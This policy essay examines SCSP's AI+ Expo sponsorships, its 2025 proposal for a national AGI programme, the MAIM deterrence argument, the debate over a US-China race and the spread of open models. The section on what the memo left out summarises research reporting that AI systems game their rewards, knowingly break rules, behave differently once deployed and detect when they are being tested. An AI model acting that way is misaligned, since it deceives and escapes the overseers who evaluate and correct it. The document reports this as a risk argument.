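SCSP's published agenda for 2026 included speakers from well outside defence, such as the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a member of the Federal Communications Commission and the acting secretary of labor. OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Perplexity each had 15 minutes on stage to give demonstrations. Other organisations, including the Atlantic Council, the Fusion Industry Association and the Copyright Alliance, ran their own sessions in side rooms. SCSP held day-long discussions of Taiwan, African uses of AI, cooperation with India and the lessons of the war in Ukraine.

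Some of the programme was entertainment. In *The Countdown is On*, Bajraktari (2026) promised drone races between American service members and AI-controlled drones, a robot orchestra, and a contest in which visitors could build robots and make them fight. He also claimed that the technologies and alliances discussed at the four-day trade show would "determine whether the next century is defined by American values".

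### What sponsors pay for

A company can rent a booth at the Expo or sponsor it. The cheapest booth for 2027, which is for start-ups, costs $2,200, and sponsors pay far more. SCSP's *Sponsorship Levels & Benefits* (2025) describes the four sponsorship levels for the 2026 Expo.

| Price | Booth | Speaking | People at VIP events |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 600 square feet | Stage session and two demonstrations | 4 |
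| $125,000 | 400 square feet | Stage session and one demonstration | 3 |
| $50,000 | 200 square feet | Stage session | 2 |
| $25,000 | 100 square feet | Half-hour programme in a side room | 1 |

SCSP valued the largest booth at $45,000, so a sponsor at the top level paid about $255,000 for everything else, including a guest appearance on SCSP's podcast, a feature in its newsletter and the sponsor's name on a meeting room. In 2024 the top level had cost $250,000, and even the $25,000 level included a place on a panel, according to SCSP's information packet (2024). In 2026 the cheapest level that included a stage session cost $50,000.

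Sponsors develop these sessions themselves, but the subject has to fit the event's charitable purposes, and sponsors must not plan to use the time to advertise their products. Tax law probably explains the advertising rule, because an American charity can owe tax on advertising income but usually not on a sponsor's payment if it only thanks the sponsor in return. The rule has limited practical effect because a company that sells software for tracing supply chains can spend 25 minutes telling officials that supply chains are an area of conflict, without mentioning the software. Exiger, a sponsor that sells such software, had a session on the central stage in 2026 called "A New Domain of Warfare: Supply Chains, AI and the Fight for Economic Dominance". The agenda listed Exiger's name beside the title but did not show whether the slot came with its sponsorship.

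Microsoft, Google and Palantir, which sells data software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, sponsored the first Expo. In 2025 the sponsors included the chip designers AMD, Arm and Qualcomm, as well as OpenAI, whose support SCSP (2025) announced four days before the opening. SCSP's *Lockheed Martin, Qualcomm, Booz Allen Hamilton and Domino Data Lab Partner* (2025) also names Lockheed Martin and Booz Allen Hamilton, and another SCSP release names the missile maker RTX. Google sponsored the Expo again in 2026.

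SCSP does not appear to have published its income from sponsors. If all 36 sponsors in 2025 paid at least $25,000, the lowest sponsorship price in both 2024 and 2026, they paid at least $900,000 in total. A convention centre is expensive to hire, so Schmidt may still have covered much of the cost. But SCSP now takes money from companies that its policy advice could help or hurt, so Schmidt's investments are no longer the only financial interest to consider when reading that advice.

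### Robots for America

On 8 May 2026, a group of robotics companies launched Robots for America at a session of the AI+ Expo. The coalition lobbies for federal help to put more robots in American factories, and its founding members include Formic, Machina Labs, Path Robotics and Standard Bots. Robots for America said it had formed at the "direct request" of officials from the White House science office, the Commerce Department, the Small Business Administration and the Senate, who wanted the industry to produce a single plan.

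The coalition asked the government to reduce the financial risk of trying out robots, change how the tax code treats automation, speed up permits, train workers, and make it easier to use self-driving vehicles in supply chains. It argues that small and medium-sized manufacturers lack the money and expertise to automate on their own. This is plausible, but the companies making this argument sell the robots, and no trade union is among the founding members they named.

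If the coalition's account is right, officials asked an industry what it wanted, and the industry answered at an event that many officials attended. SCSP had its own interest in the subject, having set up a robotics commission in March with Senators Ted Budd and Elissa Slotkin as co-chairs alongside Bajraktari. The companies could have launched their coalition elsewhere, so the Expo mainly gave them a date and an audience. The launch will matter only if Congress or an agency adopts some of the proposals.

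### Press coverage and protests

Reporters at the first Expo concentrated on weapons and China. The Wire China's *What Happened At America's Own Military-Civil Fusion Fair* (2024) takes its title from military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of making civilian companies and the armed forces share technology. American officials often cite that policy as a reason to restrict trade with China. The article opens at a Palantir stand, where a former submarine officer was demonstrating mapping software, using a crisis near Taiwan's Kinmen island as the example. The title's comparison with China is a little unfair, since American companies can refuse to work with the Pentagon, as Google did over Project Maven.

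By 2024 fewer companies wanted to refuse defence work. Asked whether Silicon Valley should work on national defence, the CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, said, "I think that debate's over" (Poulson 2024, *U.S. tech industry gathers to organize against China*). Google was a sponsor by then. In the bookstore at the 2026 Expo, the journalist Katrina Manson discussed her book about Project Maven.

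The Guardian's account of the 2024 event became known for a remark by Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, who shared a stage with Schmidt: "The peace activists are war activists. We are the peace activists." The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, quoted the report in a commentary that mocked the idea that AI weapons could save the world from destruction. Karp was making the usual case for deterrence, that an enemy will not attack a country with better weapons. A presenter for the drone maker Mach Industries made the same case on an Expo stage, according to an article excerpted in The Living Library's *The war over the peace business*. Deterrence can work, but it depends on what the other side believes and how it responds, and an audience can learn little about either from a sales demonstration.

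The protests in 2025 were about Gaza. Members of Code Pink, an anti-war group, interrupted Schmidt's talk with chants of "No Tech for Genocide" and accused him of supporting Israel's military. Poulson reported in *Code Pink disrupts former Google CEO's interview at his DC AI expo* that minutes earlier, in the same room, the retired general Joseph Dunford had suggested that the United States would probably go to war with Iran alongside Israel within 30 to 90 days. American aircraft bombed Iran less than three weeks later.

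Code Pink and another group, No Tech for Apartheid, disrupted the 2025 Expo at least five times. Poulson wrote in *Google-affiliated military AI expo cracks down on journalists amid Code Pink disruptions* that SCSP's chief operating officer, Michael Gable, gave security guards new instructions near the end, and that a guard then applied the stricter checks to Poulson despite having confirmed that he was a journalist. Poulson is a long-standing critic of Schmidt, but his account is first-hand. Any organiser would try to stop repeated interruptions, but checks on reporters fit poorly with an event that SCSP promotes as open to everyone.

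*Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war* (Goldman, 2025) is the fullest independent report on the 2025 Expo. Goldman found "soft lobbying" everywhere. Tesla was demonstrating self-driving technology while Elon Musk pressed lawmakers on the rules for autonomous vehicles, and the governor of Mississippi was there to attract data centres. In his keynote, Schmidt described the armed forces he would build from scratch, in which high-flying surveillance drones would find targets and send bomber drones to attack them. Schmidt, who by then had his own drone company, said many companies that wanted to build such systems were at the show, and that he wanted "a small amount of the government's money" to go to them.

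Goldman also found dissent inside the hall. The International Committee of the Red Cross asked visitors to its booth whether AI makes wars better or worse, and a student in a wargames club told her that this should be a "sobering moment".

Bajraktari defended the Expo to Goldman by arguing that "Washington is not a tech city", yet officials there write the policies on technology. He wanted to bring companies, universities and government into one place. This is a good reason to hold the event, because officials who have watched a drone fail or questioned an engineer should write better rules than officials who have only read about the technology. Free entry also lets in students, small firms and critics who could not afford a normal defence trade show. But officials also need to hear from people with no product to sell, and the Expo's prices make that harder. The Red Cross could put its question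 to people walking past, while a company could pay $50,000 to plan its own session on a stage.

### People who moved between these bodies

In 2023 Schmidt called former commission staff "emissaries" in government. Bajraktari had himself come from government, where he joined the Defense Department in 2010 and later served as chief of staff to H. R. McMaster, Trump's national security adviser in 2017 and 2018. He then ran the commission and, after it, SCSP. He knew how the agencies worked and whom to call, which helps explain how a new think tank could get a national security adviser to speak at its first summit.

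Several commissioners gained influence before the commission closed. Jason Matheny went to work at the White House in March 2021. Andy Jassy became chief executive of Amazon that July, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft joined President Biden's council of science advisers in September. Andrew Moore left Google after the commission ended and in April 2023 became an adviser on AI to US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. That year he also helped lead SCSP's task force on generative AI. José-Marie Griffiths remained president of Dakota State University, which became a sponsor of the Expo, and she was listed as a speaker in 2026.

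These careers are unsurprising, since Congress and the Pentagon had picked the commissioners for their seniority and expertise. Jassy had run Amazon's cloud business for years and would probably have been promoted without serving on the commission. Matheny's move matters more because he could work on chip policy in his new job.

Mike Gallagher belonged to neither the commission nor SCSP, but his career shows more clearly how the Expo connects politicians with companies. In September 2023, as chairman of the House committee on competition with China, he gave a video address to SCSP's summit, published as *Chairman Gallagher's Virtual Remarks* (Gallagher, 2023). He praised SCSP for producing "actionable concepts" for keeping America's military and technological advantages. He left Congress in April 2024 and joined Palantir that summer. In SCSP's *Palantir, Accenture Federal Services, American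 Security Fund, Windsurf, and Arm Partner* (2025), he explains, as Palantir's head of defence, why the company was sponsoring the Expo and warns of an "AI arms race" with China. His views on China had not changed, so there is no reason to think that Palantir shaped them, but an argument he had made as a legislator now also helped to sell his employer's products.

Anne Neuberger followed a similar path. She was Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, and SCSP's 2026 agenda lists her as a senior adviser to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Many people in Washington change jobs this way, and the law allows it within limits. Outsiders can watch the panels but not the VIP events, where sponsors' representatives may meet officials in private. Unlike the commission, SCSP has no duty to open its meetings.

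Sullivan left government in January 2025 and now teaches at Harvard. On 5 October 2026 he and Bajraktari appeared at a forum there, and both described a close race with China. Sullivan put the American lead in the most advanced AI at about six months and cautioned that the effort to stay ahead should not come at the expense of safety (*Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). Four years earlier, on SCSP's stage, he had said he wanted the largest possible lead in chips. Six months is much less than he had hoped the controls would secure, although a lead in chips is different from a lead in AI models, and the American lead in models might have been smaller still without the controls.

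## 2024 and 2025: the proposal for a national AGI programme

In its May 2024 strategy, SCSP listed a national effort to reach AGI among many other goals. On 30 September Bajraktari focused on the idea in a *Foreign Policy* article, "The Artificial General Intelligence Presidency Is Coming". He argued that AGI would probably arrive during the next president's term, so the winner of November's election had to prepare for it.

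That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, made a similar recommendation for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grouped this recommendation with statements by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who both said that a more democratic world depended on democracies reaching AGI before China.

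SCSP turned the idea into a plan for Donald Trump's incoming staff in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. PJ Maykish, a senior adviser at SCSP, explained the plan on 10 January 2025 on the think tank's podcast, *Memos to the President* (2025).

SCSP expected "the next level of AGI" in 2025. This forecast is less dramatic than it sounds, because SCSP was using a scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who divide AGI into five levels. They had put ChatGPT at the lowest, "emerging", which is roughly the ability of an unskilled person. The next level, "competent", means doing at least as well as half of skilled adults on most mental tasks. As evidence for its forecast, SCSP cited a blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bajraktari's own article.

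That was weak support, but Bajraktari's timing has held up well. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. It also reports Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI system must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments: 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

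### How SCSP compared the two countries

SCSP's memo *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* compared the United States and China on current technology, national ambition for AGI, and infrastructure. It judged that the United States led in technology, that China's government was better organised to pursue AGI, and that neither country had a clear lead in infrastructure.

| Measure | In the memo | Since then |
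|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI | American total almost nine times China's in 2023 | Nearly twelve times in 2024, by Stanford's count |
| Best models | American, but DeepSeek's V3 reportedly beat GPT-4o | American lead of about six months in October 2026, by Sullivan's estimate |
| Electricity generated | 4,439 terawatt-hours against China's 8,950 in 2022 | China passed 10,000 in 2024, while American output grew little |
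| Chips | American companies had nearly half of world sales | China made about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, by Sullivan's estimate |
| National AGI programmes | None in the United States, at least two in China | Still none in the United States |

Private investment figures exclude most of what the Chinese state spends, and SCSP itself cited estimates that Beijing had pledged well over $100 billion to its chip industry since the mid-2010s.

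The gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowed. On 20 January 2025, ten days after the podcast, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned through problems about as well as OpenAI's best public one. By October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson, Bajraktari was calling the race increasingly "neck and neck", though he agreed that the United States was still ahead.

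Sullivan, speaking at the same event, credited the American lead mostly to chips. He added that smuggling and remote access to chips in other countries brought China's effective share closer to 40%. If he is right, China gets most of its advanced computing power from chips it did not make, and the United States controls that power much less tightly than the export rules suggest.

China has an advantage in electricity, but total generation is a crude measure of it. China has about four times as many people as the United States and far more heavy industry, and data centres used only about 4% of American electricity in 2023. A company that wants to train a model cares more about how soon it can connect a new site to a power supply. China builds power stations and lines faster, which supports SCSP's conclusion better than the generation figure does.

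The comparison of ambitions is the weakest part of the memo. SCSP's evidence that China was better organised consisted mainly of two research institutes in Beijing, one working on core AGI technologies and training researchers, the other working on AGI that is "safe and controllable". SCSP also cited Xi Jinping's goal of leading the world by 2030, which concerns AI in general, not AGI specifically. For the United States, it counted only government programmes, so it left the companies that had built most of the world's leading models out of this comparison.

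### Several Manhattan Projects

SCSP wanted the government to fund several "moonshot" programmes at once, each meant to acquire AGI for national security. It reasoned that AGI depends on more than hardware, so the country could afford more than one attempt, and that different approaches would improve the chance that one succeeded. The Manhattan Project is a good precedent for trying different approaches. Its managers worked on uranium and plutonium bombs in parallel because they did not know which would be ready.

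Later events have undermined the claim about cost. Eleven days after Maykish's podcast, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. SCSP called its proposals "affordable" and gave no budget, whereas the commission had priced most of its requests in 2021.

SCSP also did not settle what kind of programme it wanted. The notes to SCSP's podcast episode *AGI with PJ Maykish* list the Apollo Program and Operation Warp Speed as further models. In the Manhattan Project, the government owned the factories and the bombs. In Warp Speed, the effort to produce COVID-19 vaccines, the government paid competing drug companies and ordered their products in advance. An AGI programme modelled on Warp Speed would leave the technology with companies such as OpenAI and Google, while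 one modelled on the Manhattan Project would give the government control of it.

The most concrete proposal was a "Washington D.C. AGI System", a large computing cluster on a military base in the region. A general would run it under the President's AI adviser. SCSP expected military engineers and quick permits to speed up construction, and officials would have AGI applications nearby. In October 2025 the Air Force adopted part of this idea for a different purpose, offering companies land on five bases for data centres that the companies would build and own.

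To get the programmes started, SCSP proposed a six-month steering committee that would report directly to the President. Its model was the National Defense Research Committee, which President Roosevelt set up in June 1940 on the advice of the engineer Vannevar Bush. That committee had its own money and gave contracts to universities and companies, most successfully for radar. It also took over the early research on uranium, but the army did not begin the Manhattan Project until 1942. Six months was therefore a short time to repeat what the committee had done. For the longer term, SCSP wanted a small team of strategists under the Vice President, a smaller version of the technology council that the commission had failed to get.

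A national infrastructure bank would make low-interest loans, guarantee loans from private lenders and buy shares in large AGI projects. The government would repay a guaranteed loan if the borrower could not, so companies could borrow more cheaply and taxpayers would carry the risk. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres, so money turned out not to be the main obstacle. A public bank might have done more for power companies and smaller AI firms, which find it harder to borrow.

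SCSP also asked the National Security Council to prepare options for the President to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that an enemy had turned against the United States. Its examples were systems that design biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks or spread propaganda. SCSP argued that the government had organised for cyber warfare too late, although President Reagan's officials had seen the problem in 1984. The memo does not cover what evidence the President would need before attacking, or how a nuclear-armed country might respond.

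Finally, SCSP wanted the officials who try to stop the spread of chemical, biological and radiological weapons to do the same for AGI. This counter-proliferation work would include strict export controls on source code, chip designs and training data, along with mandatory cybersecurity standards for developers. Software is harder to control than physical materials, because a thief can copy a model without removing it and a rival can train a cheaper model on its answers. Chips are the part of the plan most like uranium, but Sullivan's figures suggest that large numbers of them still get past export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most capable closed models, but these were part of the worldwide rule that Trump's officials withdrew in May.

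Trump has not created a national AGI programme. In the order launching the Genesis Mission, he compared it with the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is scientific research. American companies built systems such as GPT-6 Astra without a national programme. SCSP had warned that "fragmented efforts" and weak pilot programmes would hand leadership to China over time, but China did not take the lead in the following two years. A government programme might have produced a lead of more than six months, though it might also have drawn engineers and chips away from the companies making the progress.

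### What the memo left out

SCSP admitted that it had no answer on open models. It wrote that rival nations could easily turn them into weapons and that the country needed "a simple position" on how to limit the harm. It also listed "the nationalization issue" and asked the government to clarify its own role and that of private companies. The government would need to know who will own the resulting technology before it starts a Manhattan Project for AGI.

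The more serious omission is the possibility of an AGI system escaping its makers' control. The word "controllable" appears once, in the description of the Chinese institute. SCSP came closest when it called for international cooperation on AGI security and for "norms and standards to mitigate global risks". It knew about the problem, because it had warned in its 2023 report on generative AI of systems that do not do what their makers intend.

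*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why this matters for a crash programme. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding them for good results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Rewards also shape a system's behaviour in training without revealing the reasons for it, so the system may behave differently once people use it. Rendall and colleagues cite incident reports from August 2026 on systems that knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward. They add that leading models can often detect when someone is testing them. A government in a hurry would have less time to investigate these problems and more reason to keep its findings secret.

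Leopold Aschenbrenner made an argument for racing in 2024 that does take the danger seriously. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it for safety, by pausing to study its systems before making them more powerful. SCSP did not use this argument. The argument is weak if the lead is only six months, since a three-month pause would use up half of it. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the Trump administration cares enough about the danger to pause, and they warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. SCSP's plan for a cluster under a general, with ready access for officials, contains no safeguard against that.

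### "Superintelligence Strategy"

In March 2025, two months after the memo, Schmidt co-wrote a paper that gave very different advice. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued against an American project to build superintelligence, which it defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time and moved to Meta three months later to lead its work on superintelligence.

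Their argument starts with the advantage that SCSP wanted to win. Whoever alone controlled a superintelligence might acquire weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by finding every enemy submarine or stopping every missile. Hendrycks called this a "strategic monopoly on power" in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, his summary of the paper. Rival governments would foresee this and try to prevent it. They could spy on the project, sabotage it with cyber attacks and, if that failed, bomb its data centres. Because each side expects the other to wreck any attempt at dominance, neither has much reason to make one.

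Hendrycks and colleagues named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believed it already described the position of the United States and China. The danger of losing control strengthens their argument. Beijing would want to stop an American superintelligence project even if it trusted American intentions, because a superintelligence that escaped would threaten China as well.

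On this view, a Manhattan Project is a poor plan because it cannot stay secret and gives rivals a target. Hendrycks and colleagues also rejected nationalising the AI companies. They wanted governments to make deterrence more stable by making clear what would provoke sabotage and by putting large data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. SCSP, by contrast, had proposed putting its main cluster near Washington.

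Both texts include plans to disable dangerous AI systems and to keep the technology from spreading, and both favour a strong American industry. But SCSP treated sabotage as an option for the American president, while Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that China had the same option.

In the memo, SCSP promises that the United States can "secure dominance for the next century", which is the kind of ambition that Schmidt and his co-authors expected rivals to answer with force. SCSP's defenders could say that several programmes to build useful AGI for the government are not the same as one secret bid for superintelligence. Some of the proposals, such as a steering committee or a loan to a power company, would indeed hardly provoke an attack, but this defence does not cover the memo's overall purpose. The memo appeared under SCSP's name alone, so it may reflect the staff's views more than their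 chairman's.

MAIM has serious problems of its own. A government would have to attack a company's computers because of what they might produce later, with no agreed sign that it was time to attack, whereas in a nuclear war the event that calls for retaliation is unmistakable. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* objected that cyber attacks rarely disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that dozens of large data centres belong to several separate companies. Bombing the data centres would do more damage, but it would mean attacking a nuclear power.

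Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over something that looks harmless from outside, and cite a 2025 RAND Corporation working paper on preventive attack in support. In a RAND collection published the same year, the political scientist James Fearon argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If he is right, a rival has less to fear from losing the race and so less reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues accept that a government might risk war if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

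By 2026 AI was doing much of the engineering behind new AI systems, the development that Hendrycks and colleagues thought most likely to alarm rivals. Rendall and colleagues describe this as arguably an early stage of self-improvement, but they mention no Chinese attack on an American laboratory in response. This casts doubt on MAIM as a description of how governments already behave. MAIM is still a useful objection to SCSP's memo, because a publicly declared programme to dominate the next century would make an attack more likely than ordinary commercial progress does.

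### Schmidt on the fixation with AGI

In April 2025, at an SCSP event, Schmidt described what he called the "San Francisco consensus", a belief among people in the industry that AGI would arrive within three to five years. But in August, he and Selina Xu, who researches China and technology in his office, wrote in the *New York Times* that it was uncertain how soon AGI would arrive. They thought Silicon Valley had become so fixated on AGI that it was alienating the public and neglecting what existing AI could do.

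Schmidt and Xu cited a survey in which more than three-quarters of AI researchers doubted that enlarging current systems would lead to AGI. Progress since then has made those doubts look much too strong. Their main argument, which does not depend on the survey, was that the United States could fall behind China because China cared less about surpassing human intelligence and more about putting AI to use. SCSP also came to stress putting AI to use.

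In January Schmidt's think tank, SCSP, had told Trump's staff in a memo that China's political system was better organised than America's to pursue AGI. In August Schmidt told newspaper readers that China was far less interested in AGI than Silicon Valley was. These claims are hard to reconcile, though both could be true of different parts of China, since a few institutes and companies can pursue AGI while the government concentrates on using AI in factories and hospitals. But the memo did not mention that most Chinese policy on AI had an aim other than AGI.

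### Is there a race to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the risks of AI, concluded in a 2026 chapter, "The most dangerous fiction", that the account of China racing the United States to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Rendall and colleagues quote this and largely agree. They don't see the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they do not think China is obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They also point to Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the first country to build AGI would dominate the century would be unlikely to let its rival buy the chips to build it.

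The story of a race with China is useful to American companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI used the race to argue against rules on copyrighted training material. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites Stargate as an example of a vast project that companies justify by the need to keep up, and argues that the fear of falling behind also lets them shape the rules they work under. This criticism applies fairly well to SCSP, whose chairman owns part of Anthropic and whose annual Expo OpenAI has sponsored. But people who profit from the story may still be right, and whether they are depends on what China is doing.

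In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, which considers four interpretations of China's behaviour and concludes that the truth is "messy" and each is partly right. *Superpowers and AGI* finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's AI priorities, but that it is not the "North Star" for Chinese developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Some Chinese companies do aim to build AGI. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) note in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* that Alibaba's chief executive has called it his company's primary objective.

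Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism therefore applies well to SCSP's memo, which opens with the statement that the two countries are "openly competing for global leadership in AGI". It applies less well to the commission's 2021 warning, which was about AI as a whole, a field China had openly planned to lead.

Supporters of racing can reply that China's intentions matter less than the way a lead in AI grows. Amadori and colleagues call this argument the "dominance doctrine" and set out its steps. Once AI can do most of the work of AI research, the leading country improves faster than its rivals, so even a small lead keeps growing. That country then uses its AI to design weapons and run its industries, until it can disarm its opponents with little loss to itself. If this is correct, the United States has to stay ahead even though China is not yet racing, because China could start at any time. Ó hÉigeartaigh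 himself grants that AI might reach a point where the leader can hold its advantage indefinitely.

The argument holds only if every step does, and it also relies on an assumption that SCSP did not state, that the winner can control what it has built. Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as the main difference between people who expect dominance and people who expect extinction.

It is also uncertain whether better AI would make a country more powerful. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, called it a "weird obsession" to think that the first country with AGI would gain an economic, political or military edge. The Center for AI Policy's *There's Nothing Hypothetical About Genius-Level AI* answers sceptics by listing tests in which people could not tell AI's work from a human's. Events have since supported this reply to people who thought AGI was decades away, but it does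 not address Triolo's point about what a country gains by being first.

CNAS does address that point, arguing that a country with AGI would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes prove unworkable. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from the Georgetown centre that Jason Matheny founded, reaches a similar conclusion and describes six ways a country or company might turn better AI into profit or military success. Both think tanks still worry about China. CNAS wants the United States to stop its technology from helping Chinese AI, to rehearse deciding whether to intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

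Believing in a race can also create one, since American officials would cite any Chinese programme started in response to theirs as proof. In 2025 three RAND researchers, Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, analysed the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither competed. Whether the race has this structure depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AGI. If that danger is high enough, competing is a bad choice even for a country sure of coming first. SCSP left the danger out, which made racing look like a much better choice.

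### The talks with China in 2026

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI, although neither government would have much reason to discuss limits on it if both fully accepted the dominance doctrine. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. After another summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

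The two presidents returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke (December 2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such commitment in the written statements after the talks.

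The talks give some support to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rendall, who think cooperation is possible and an all-out race is a choice. But China may still want to win, since rivals often negotiate while they compete. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties in the 1970s and kept building missiles. An incident channel could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it would not limit how powerful either country's systems become.

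Sullivan told the Harvard audience in October that he did not think China was ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", meaning limits on how fast the most advanced systems improve, though he expected the two countries to need some kind of diplomacy eventually. At the same event, Bajraktari called for the United States to be more aggressive in building a common set of technologies with its allies. SCSP's memo had contained one sentence on international cooperation on AGI security, among its defensive measures, and had not mentioned negotiating with Beijing.

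## 2025 and 2026: technology adoption, open models, robotics and quantum

After the AGI memo, SCSP turned increasingly to how countries make and use technology. In 2025 and 2026 it published reports on China's electric car industry, China's commercial space companies, AI tools for intelligence officers and the effect of AI on jobs in the US Army. Much of this work concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. A country can invent the best version of a technology and still gain little if another country builds more of it and uses it sooner. Schmidt and Xu had made a similar point about AI in the *New York Times* in August 2025.

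### "The Open Frontier" and Chinese open models

In October 2026 SCSP published *The Open Frontier: How America Wins the AI Diffusion Race*. It makes SCSP's case on diffusion and on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt. SCSP had been wary of such models in 2024, and it had admitted in the AGI memo that it had no answer to their risks.

Others in Washington and the industry were already arguing for American open models. In an open letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August, the signatories wrote that American leadership would depend more on a "strong, open ecosystem that diffuses into every sector" than on any one frontier model. Microsoft rents out the computers on which many companies run their models, so it can profit from wider use of AI whichever model is most popular.

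The basic argument for open models is that a company has less reason to pay for a better model if it can download one for free and adapt it to its own data. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, extended this argument in a staff paper, *Two Loops* (2026). According to the paper, cheap open models make it easier for Chinese firms to use AI in factories, logistics and robots. That use produces data from the physical world, which American laboratories cannot easily get even if their models score higher on tests.

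There is strong evidence that Chinese open models are good enough for this. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) counted GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese, among the most capable open models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that on 1 September the top four models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open. The best open model was three points behind the leader and cost 60% as much to use.

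The companies making these models have changed quickly. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of important open releases. The 2023 releases it lists came from the American company Meta and the French company Mistral, while those from between February and August 2026 all came from Chinese companies.

*America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, cites a finding that Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. This is better evidence of what programmers choose when they want a model they can change than of China's share of all AI use, which it exaggerates by leaving out everyone who uses Claude, GPT or Gemini through an app. Sequoia also thinks that most American AI start-ups use Chinese open models somewhere in their products.

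That makes it hard to measure who is ahead in a diffusion race. If an Ohio manufacturer runs its warehouse on Qwen, the United States has succeeded in adopting AI, but with a Chinese model. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* warns that comparisons of the two countries credit America with adoption that partly depends on Chinese models. A government that only wanted its companies to become more productive would not need to care where their models came from, so the case for American open models needs a further reason, such as security or influence abroad.

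China may gain less influence from its open models than it seems. SCSP warned in 2022 that countries which depended on Chinese technology would start to side with Beijing. A telephone network depends on its supplier for parts and repairs, but a downloaded model keeps working without its maker, so users would depend on China mainly for the next version. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, describes African developers as choosing models for practical reasons: cost, access and control. An American model that was cheap and easy to adapt could win many of them back, but speeches about democratic values probably would not.

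It is also unclear how long China will keep giving its models away. Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. But *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) concluded that state support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models and might not continue. If Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models openly, developers abroad would have to look elsewhere, and an American alternative would be more valuable.

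Security is the hardest part of the problem. As Hedlin points out, users can often remove an open model's safeguards, and this is as true of American models as of Chinese ones. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent Chinese models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier at hacking tasks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders now have about half a year after a dangerous skill first appears before it is freely available.

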